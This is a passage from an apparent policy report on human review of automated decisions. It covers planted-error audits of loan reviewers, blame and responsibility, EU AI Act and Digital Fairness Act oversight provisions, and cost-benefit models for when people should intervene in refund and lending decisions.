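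The ICO took a similar view in 2019. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions might count as solely automated. A careful reviewer could still routinely agree with accurate software, as long as there was evidence of the review.

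A high override rate is also ambiguous. The ICO notes in its current draft that frequent changes to decisions after customers complain may point to a faulty system. They may also reflect new evidence from customers, or reviewers who distrust the software. Someone has to know what the correct decisions were to tell these causes apart.

### Planting known errors

In airport security, Threat Image Projection inserts fictional images of dangerous items into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals, so the right answers are known in advance. The screener has to respond, and then learns whether they found or missed the item. The EDPS recommends the method mainly for keeping people alert, but the results also show how many of the inserted threats screeners catch.

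The lender's auditor could do the same with 1,000 old loan files. In 950 of them, independent experts agree that a refusal was correct. In the other 50, the applicant should have received a loan, but the software recommended refusal. The auditor mixes the files, gives them to reviewers as ordinary work and prevents any result from reaching a real applicant.

Suppose the reviewers overturn 15 of the 50 wrong refusals. They have detected 30% of the errors, but another 50 files might have produced a somewhat different figure. A 95% interval gives a range of detection rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

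*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is 0.30, *n* is 50 and *z* is 1.96, so the interval runs from about 19% to 44%. The whole interval is below 50%, which is evidence against a lender's claim that its staff catch at least half of all errors. With 200 planted errors and 60 overturned, the detection rate would still be 30%, but the interval would narrow to about 24% to 37%.

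A high score can also be inconclusive. If reviewers caught 45 of 50 errors, the interval would run from about 79% to 96%, so the result would not quite establish a detection rate of at least 80%. The lender should choose its required detection rate before seeing the results.

The auditor must also count mistakes in the other direction. Suppose reviewers overturn 19 of the 950 correct refusals, or 2%. Together with the 35 errors they missed, that makes 54 wrong outcomes, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed anything. (The two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious. One denies someone a loan, and the other may give someone a debt they cannot afford.)

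A detection rate shows that review fails but not why. The auditor can learn more by following what happened to each planted error:

| What happened to the 50 planted errors | Number | What a large drop from the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer opened the applicant's documents | 35 | Too little time or attention, or too much trust in the software |
| The reviewer noted a doubt | 24 | Poor information or training |
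| The reviewer tried to change the decision | 18 | Fear of the consequences, or the wrong incentives |
| The system accepted the change | 15 | A missing or faulty means of intervention |
| The change came before the deadline for sending the letter | 12 | A process that is too slow |

In this example, the biggest losses come in the first two rows. More authority would save few applicants unless reviewers also had time to open the files and could recognise what was wrong. If the harm begins when the letter goes out, only the 12 timely corrections count, so the useful detection rate is 24%.

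The result depends on which errors the auditor plants. Reviewers can easily spot an extra zero on a payslip but may miss a biased score, because it can look normal in every individual file. The auditor should draw errors from past complaints and known system failures, and report the results for each type separately. Detecting unfair treatment of a group may require comparing many files, because no single reviewer could see the pattern.

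People may also perform better in the test than at work. The planted errors make up 5% of the files, but the software might be wrong in only 0.5% of real cases. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when failures are rare. Spreading the files over several months would make the test more realistic. Staff should know that the lender plants test cases, but not when.

An average can hide differences between reviewers. If five people each received ten errors, one might have caught nine and the other four six in total. The interval above would then be too narrow, because it was calculated as if the cases were independent. The lender should find out what the best reviewer does before it disciplines the others.

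Planted errors test how well reviewers work, but they do not replace the review of real decisions, because spot checks do not count as meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft.

### Does a reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

A lender whose staff miss 35 of 50 errors can still tell customers and regulators that a person confirms every refusal. In 2022, Ben Green argued that requirements for human oversight can legitimise flawed systems in this way. He analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and, according to Sterz and colleagues, found that they called for limits on solely automated decisions and stressed the need for human discretion.

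Green objects that such policies assume an ability people may not have. Authorities accept a risky system because they expect a person to correct its mistakes. If that person cannot do so reliably, the safeguard protects the system from criticism without protecting the people the system affects. Green therefore wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

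The EDPS describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. Its providers assumed that doctors would notice the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the software. The EDPS adds that relying on people to catch errors can also lead organisations to test their software less thoroughly.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made an earlier version of this criticism in 1983. She pointed out that organisations automate a task because a machine does it better, and then ask a person to check the machine. She thought this made real-time monitoring impossible. Her argument is strongest when checking means repeating the machine's calculation. But a loan officer doesn't have to predict defaults better than software to notice that it has misread a payslip.

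Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but they cite studies in which operators did find errors and others in which better design helped. In one design, the software produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software decides alone. Otherwise, a person picks from the set, and for some tasks this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely. But the design also reduces the person's power to correct the software. At a chosen probability of 95%, the right answer could be missing in up to one case in 20, and the person couldn't select it.

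Green is right about the burden of proof. A company that justifies a system by pointing to its reviewers should have to show how many errors they catch, and a planted-error audit is an affordable way to do that. Companies need not remove reviewers who perform badly, since more time or a better screen may fix the problem. But until it is fixed, the company should not use the reviewers to justify software it would otherwise consider too unreliable.

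### Who takes the blame

A human reviewer also gives the company someone to blame. The researcher M. C. Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

After the Tempe crash, only the operator faced criminal punishment. Aviation has long had the same problem. The EDPS notes that the label "pilot error" can hide poor training, bad procedures or a confusing cockpit. It recommends that when a controller misses an alert, investigators ask why there were so many alerts to manage and whether the procedures helped.

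The nearest person sometimes deserves part of the blame, as in Tempe. Accountability may also make people more careful, though Sterz and colleagues warn that it can cause stress and discourage justified overrides. A rule that reviewers are never at fault would excuse someone who approved 1,000 refusals without paying attention.

The four conditions can help determine who is responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The fourth condition, fitting intentions, is necessary for effective oversight but not for responsibility, since someone who deliberately lets harm happen is still to blame. A loan officer who saw only a score lacked epistemic access and so was not responsible for missing the misread payslip, but the manager who approved that screen may have been. Several people can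 share responsibility if each could have prevented the harm. Sterz and colleagues caution that courts may apply different definitions.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than participants who had one. That fits the theory, but the experiment measured how overseers feel, while Elish's concern is that managers, courts and the public may blame them anyway.

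Giving reviewers more information and power therefore gives them more of the responsibility. Before making that change, a company should write down which mistakes a reviewer answers for and which are the responsibility of the people who chose the software, the screen and the caseload. It should also keep a record of what the reviewer saw and how long they had. After a wrong refusal, that record would help show whether the reviewer could have changed the outcome.

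## Choosing an earlier point of intervention: what regulators have proposed

A record of what the reviewer saw can explain a wrong refusal but cannot prevent it. Lawmakers have adopted or proposed several measures that could involve people earlier, though most do not apply yet. One European proposal would instead have let software decide alone more often.

### The AI Act: people must be able to override

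Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as the circumstances require, the design must enable those people to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
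- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the rules already applied and a lender's screen offered no way to change a refusal, the software company would probably be in breach of Article 14. If the screen had a button for this but managers forbade staff to use it, the lender would probably be in breach of Article 26.

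Neither article specifies when a person must step in. A lender's staff can override a refusal before it goes out or reverse it afterwards, and the lender could argue that the power to reverse it is enough. The Act is stricter about identifying people from a distance, for example by facial recognition. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

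Some systems can avoid the high-risk label if they do not materially influence a decision. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 23 June 2026, a company would not take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer who cannot in fact overturn the output.

An authority can check that a lender has appointed and trained an overseer, but Bauer points out that it cannot tell from the outputs whether that person would catch a mistake. He cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. An authority would therefore learn more by planting errors and checking whether the overseer catches them than by looking at a training certificate.

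### Whom the Act reaches

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list covers only some of the systems that matter to consumers.

| System | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? |
|---|---|
| A lender's credit scoring | Yes, Annex III lists it |
| A bank's fraud filter that blocks accounts | Generally not, because the entry on credit scoring excludes the detection of financial fraud |
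| A dispute body's software that helps to establish facts or apply the law | Yes, at least if the outcome has legal effects for the parties |
| A shop's refund or complaint software | Generally not, because Annex III has no entry for it |
| An automated driving system | Not directly, because vehicles come under type-approval law |

The Act would therefore help the man in Lisbon with the dispute body's software but not with the shop's, which refused him first. Even that help is uncertain, because the Act's preamble limits it to outcomes with legal effects. A binding decision has such effects, but a proposed settlement that either side may reject might not.

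Under type-approval law, a manufacturer must get a vehicle model approved before selling it. When the EU writes new technical rules under that law, it must take account of the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14. Article 26 is not among them, so the Act does not set requirements for the training or authority of a robotaxi company's remote staff.

### A delay of sixteen months or more

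The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that lawmakers separated the AI Act changes from the rest because the August deadline was close. Member states' representatives confirmed a deal on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026).

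The delay became law on 27 July, so the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A dispute body's software will have to allow effective oversight more than nine months before the parties gain the right to a human reviewer in September 2028. But the Act generally exempts systems already in use when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that buys a scoring system in November 2027 could avoid Article 14 for years, so it should ask the supplier to meet the article's requirements anyway.

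Bauer argues that until late 2027 the parties will have to settle by contract whether human oversight is real. A firm that supplies expert reviewers could promise to pay when they fail, but the client can collect only when it can prove the failure. To cover the client's loss on average, the promise must satisfy:

*payment ≥ loss ÷ chance of proving the failure*

If each failure costs the client €10,000 and the client can prove only half of them, the supplier must promise €20,000 for each proven failure. A court may refuse to enforce a sum so far above the loss. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human oversight as a reason to enforce such a sum.

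### Article 22: a proposal to rely on people less

The Digital Omnibus would also loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender that relies on the contract exception must now show that a solely automated decision is necessary. Under the Commission's proposal, the lender could use the exception even if a person could have made the decision.

For the woman who needed €3,000 by Friday, this would move human intervention from before the refusal to after it. The lender would no longer have to explain why nobody looked at her application first. Industry supporters regard the change as a clarification. It would end an argument about what "necessary" means, but by removing the main reason for a lender with enough staff to involve them before a refusal.

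The change has not become law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise from the Council appeared to drop the change to Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present".

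Governments can still restore what they have removed, and Parliament must also agree to any final text. The presidency circulated a revised version on 21 May (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). In November, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) still listed the Omnibus among the Commission's proposals. A lender should therefore design for Article 22 as it stands.

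### The Digital Fairness Act: a person behind the chatbot

The AI Act does not cover most refund software, and Article 22 may not cover a refusal worth €90. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, noted that the Commission's review had identified a related gap: consumers had no general EU right to reach a human when a company used a chatbot.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, companies could keep their chatbots but would have to let existing customers speak to real staff if a problem remains unsolved. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this as a right to communicate with a human in customer service.

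The man in Lisbon could then reach an employee of the shop on 2 October, the day the software refused him. An employee who compared the courier's photograph with the man's front door could pay him at once. Under the dispute rules alone, he has no right to human review until the dispute body's software rejects his complaint 43 days later.

As with the human contact rule for financial services, this works only if the employee can change the outcome. Otherwise, a shop might try to comply by having an employee read out the software's answer. Parliament and the Council could prevent this by requiring that the employee have the authority to reconsider the decision.

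Before the proposal appeared, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objected that existing laws already guarantee human oversight wherever automation is involved. They do so for some decisions, such as a refused loan, but not for every small refund, where a customer is most likely to deal only with a chatbot.

The proposal would carry stronger enforcement than most complaint rules. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a breach of the new digital fairness duties would automatically count as an unfair practice, and that the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover in certain cross-border cases. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the GDPR and the AI Act would prevail over the proposal where they conflict with it.

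Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the regulation enters into force. To help the man in Lisbon in October 2028, it would have to enter into force by early October 2027, less than eleven months after the Commission proposed it. That would be quick for a law of this size, and Lewis Silkin expects the text to change in negotiation.

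### Approving what a shopping agent buys

Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act (unrelated to Article 26 of the AI Act) puts human intervention before a decision takes effect, but the person is the consumer. It covers software that can conclude contracts for its user, such as an agent that reorders household supplies. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that on first use the consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

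- confirm every contract;
- confirm only some contracts, for example those above a set price;
- let the agent buy without confirmation.

The consumer could change the setting at any time. Someone who chose to confirm purchases above €50 would control cheaper orders through a limit set in advance and approve more expensive ones individually. They would not have to approve every order of washing powder, but a mistaken order for a €900 machine would wait for their confirmation.

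If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the consumer has chosen. A provider that earns commission on most purchases could therefore rarely offer full autonomy. The protection depends on consumers reading the disclosure, and people who wanted an agent so they could avoid such decisions may confirm purchases out of habit.

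The rule would not cover financial services, where a mistaken contract could do much more damage. In December, techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act* still described the measures as draft proposals.

### Driving: guidance on handovers, with remote staff left for later

The UN's draft guidance on its new driving regulation could affect how manufacturers test handovers, but it does not change when handovers occur. The Informal Working Group on Automated Driving Systems (2026) says the draft explains the rules and introduces no new obligations.

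One proposal for the guidance covers how an automated car responds when a police officer signals to it. If the car has a fallback user, it may hand control to that user. The manufacturer may also rely on remote staff or let the officer drive. Remote staff would need to answer quickly enough to be useful, which they did not always do during the San Francisco power cut.

Another proposal, from the European Commission, concerns how much testing of the safe stop is enough. It would remove references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Manufacturers would instead explain which scenarios they chose and how many. This would leave room for different kinds of car, but it would also make rare failures easier to overlook, because a manufacturer could justify its scenarios and still test too few people to find the slowest drivers.

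UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that in September 2026 the responsible working party sent a revised version to the UN's vehicle standards forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. Some countries had wanted to finish sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

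Remote assistance is on the working group's list of future topics because the original regulations did not address it. The new UN rules therefore will not specify how many remote staff a company needs or how fast they must reply.

This also limits what the United States, which has no federal standards for remote staff, would gain from the UN's work. According to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the American representative said in January that the country intended to publish the draft global regulation for public comment. Publication is an early step that doesn't commit the government to anything. Even if regulators later adopted the whole text, they would still have to write separate standards for remote staff.

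California's SB 833 shows what a stricter approach could look like. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes the bill as a proposal to require real-time monitoring and human approval before AI carries out actions in critical infrastructure. A person could not approve every action of a moving car in advance, but prior approval could work well for a car stopped beside a school bus, as long as the person gave the right answer.

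| Measure | Status | Effect on the point of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Adopted; main duties start on 2 December 2027 | People must be able to override, but the moment is open |
| Draft guidelines on high-risk systems | Draft | A nominal reviewer does not remove the duties |
| Digital Omnibus, GDPR Article 22 | Proposal; absent from the Council's first compromise draft | Later: more decisions without a person at the start |
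| Digital Fairness Act, human contact | Proposal | Earlier on the complaint route, but still after the refusal |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Proposal | Before the contract, if the consumer chooses this or the provider has a conflict of interest |
| UN driving guidance | Draft; possible adoption in March 2027 | Unchanged |
| California SB 833 | Bill when Htin wrote | Before the action, in critical infrastructure |

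### Four ways to bring a person in sooner

An organisation does not have to wait for any of these measures. It can choose among four arrangements, alone or combined:

- *Approval before effect*: a person confirms each decision before it goes out.
- *Suspension pending review*: the decision has no effect until a person has looked at it.
- *Escalation of uncertain cases*: the software decides the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to a person.
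- *Faster later review*: the decision takes effect at once, and staff answer objections quickly.

In the earlier refund example, the company's software refuses 10,000 refunds of €90 each, 400 of them wrongly, and reviewers correct only 12 of these errors at customers' request. If correctly refused customers request reviews at the same 5% rate as wrongly refused ones, reviewers must do 500 reviews to make those 12 corrections.

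Now suppose the software can flag 1,000 doubtful cases that contain half of the errors. If staff check these cases before any refusal goes out, they will see 200 errors and, at the same 60% detection rate, correct 120. They would correct ten times as many errors as before with twice as many reviews.

The table adds two assumptions. Each review takes six minutes, and reviewers wrongly overturn 2% of the correct refusals they see.

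| Arrangement | Reviews | Staff hours | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review on request | 500 | 50 | 12 | about 10 |
| Flagged cases checked first | 1,000 | 100 | 120 | 16 |
| Every refusal checked first | 10,000 | 1,000 | 240 | 192 |

The table has no row for speeding up later review because that shortens the wait without getting more mistakes reviewed. If the company cut its review time from 30 days to two, the 12 successful customers would each get their money 28 days sooner. The other 388 would gain nothing unless the faster service encouraged some of them to ask for a review.

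Suspension helps with an account block, but suspending a refund refusal leaves the customer without his €90 unless the company pays him provisionally. If it paid all 500 people who asked, it would pay out €45,000, including €43,200 to customers it did not owe. Many more people would probably ask if asking got them paid.

A company can also use both arrangements, so that review on request catches some of the mistakes that the software did not flag or that staff missed. After staff have checked the flagged cases, 280 wrong refusals remain. If 5% of those customers ask for a review and reviewers again catch 60% of the mistakes, the company corrects about eight more.

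### Cost and delay

Checking every refusal corrects the most mistakes but may cost more than the refunds are worth. Htin proposes judging human oversight by a formula from American negligence law, named after the judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For a reviewer who misses some errors, the test becomes:

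*cost of a check < chance that the decision is wrong × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss*

At €25 an hour, a six-minute check costs €2.50. An ordinary refusal has a 4% chance of being wrong, so checking it prevents an expected loss of €2.16 (0.04 × 0.6 × €90), slightly less than the check costs. A flagged refusal has a 20% chance of being wrong, so checking it prevents an expected loss of €10.80.

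The result depends on how much a wrong decision would cost the person affected. If it cost them €1,000, perhaps through a missed rent payment and its consequences, checking even an ordinary case would prevent an expected loss of €24. The formula therefore supports prior approval for serious decisions and escalation for small ones. It leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as distress. Htin also concedes that the cost of a check is hard to define when a person cannot verify what the software found.

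Checking every refusal would also delay decisions. Four reviewers working 37.5 hours a week would need almost seven weeks to check all 10,000, but less than one week to check the flagged cases. A long queue most harms the customers whose wrong refusals the reviewers miss, because they receive the same refusal weeks later and can only then begin to complain.

A company can reduce the delay by holding only refusals for human review. If the software approves a refund, the customer can have the money immediately, because a mistaken payment costs the company €90 and the customer nothing. This reasoning does not apply to loans, because a mistaken approval can also hurt the borrower.

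### When the software is confidently wrong

Escalation depends on the software flagging the right cases. If it flagged 1,000 cases at random, they would include about 40 errors, and reviewers would correct 24. That is twice as many as review on request would correct, but it would take twice the work, so the flagging would not make review more efficient.

Some errors are especially likely to escape review. In the earlier example, one courier's faulty scanner causes 300 of the 400 wrong refusals. The delivery record looks clear each time, so the software flags none of them. If it flags half of the other 100 errors, reviewers see 50 and correct 30, instead of 120.

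Htin wants companies to use systems that flag cases unlike those the software learned from. This would help with unusual claims, but not with a false delivery record, which looks ordinary.

The company therefore needs some flags that do not depend on the software's confidence, such as a sudden rise in complaints about one courier. It should also check a random sample of unflagged cases. In the scanner example, a sample of 500 would contain about 19 errors, about 17 of them from the faulty scanner. Staff would have to call the customers to see the pattern, because the delivery records would look convincing.

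### When reviewers make good decisions worse

Prior review also creates a risk that staff will overturn correct decisions by mistake. In the table, staff who check every refusal correct 240 errors but introduce 192 new ones, so wrong outcomes fall only from 400 to 352. Staff who check only the flagged cases correct 120 errors and introduce 16, which reduces wrong outcomes to 296 with a tenth of the work.

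Review reduces the number of wrong outcomes only if:

*share of correct decisions overturned < error rate × share of errors caught ÷ (1 − error rate)*

For all 10,000 refusals the limit is 2.5%, so a slightly less careful team would do more harm than good by this count. For the flagged cases the limit is 15%. The more accurate the software already is, the more accurate its reviewers have to be. (The count treats both mistakes as equal, although a company can usually bear the loss of €90 more easily than a customer can.)

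Schwemer and Koivisto, on Verfassungsblog, criticise EU law for trusting people simply because they are people. They warn that this can preserve bad human practices while lawmakers ignore the improvements that well-designed automation could bring. They also think Article 14 of the AI Act requires almost superhuman abilities of overseers, who must monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop the system. They suggest exploring shared definitions of oversight, intervention and review across the EU's digital laws. Clearer terms would help lawyers more than reviewers, but a rule that stated the purpose of each kind of human involvement would at least make it possible to test whether people achieve it.

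The opposite danger is that people trust the machine too much. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had already malfunctioned, yet every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a marked safe route. He recommends having people record their own view first, then requiring them to reconcile it with the software's answer if the two differ.

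Flagged cases may also be harder than average. If reviewers caught only 40% of the errors in them, they would correct 80 errors instead of 120, which is still far more than 12.

A second reviewer can help, depending on which decisions require two people to agree. If two reviewers had to agree before the company reversed a refusal, it would make almost no wrong payments, but it would correct 72 errors instead of 120, assuming the reviewers made mistakes independently. If two had to agree before a flagged refusal went out, the company would correct 168 errors, but it would need 864 extra reviews and make about 16 more mistaken payments. The two-person rule for biometric identification resembles this second arrangement, because it requires agreement before anyone acts against the person identified.
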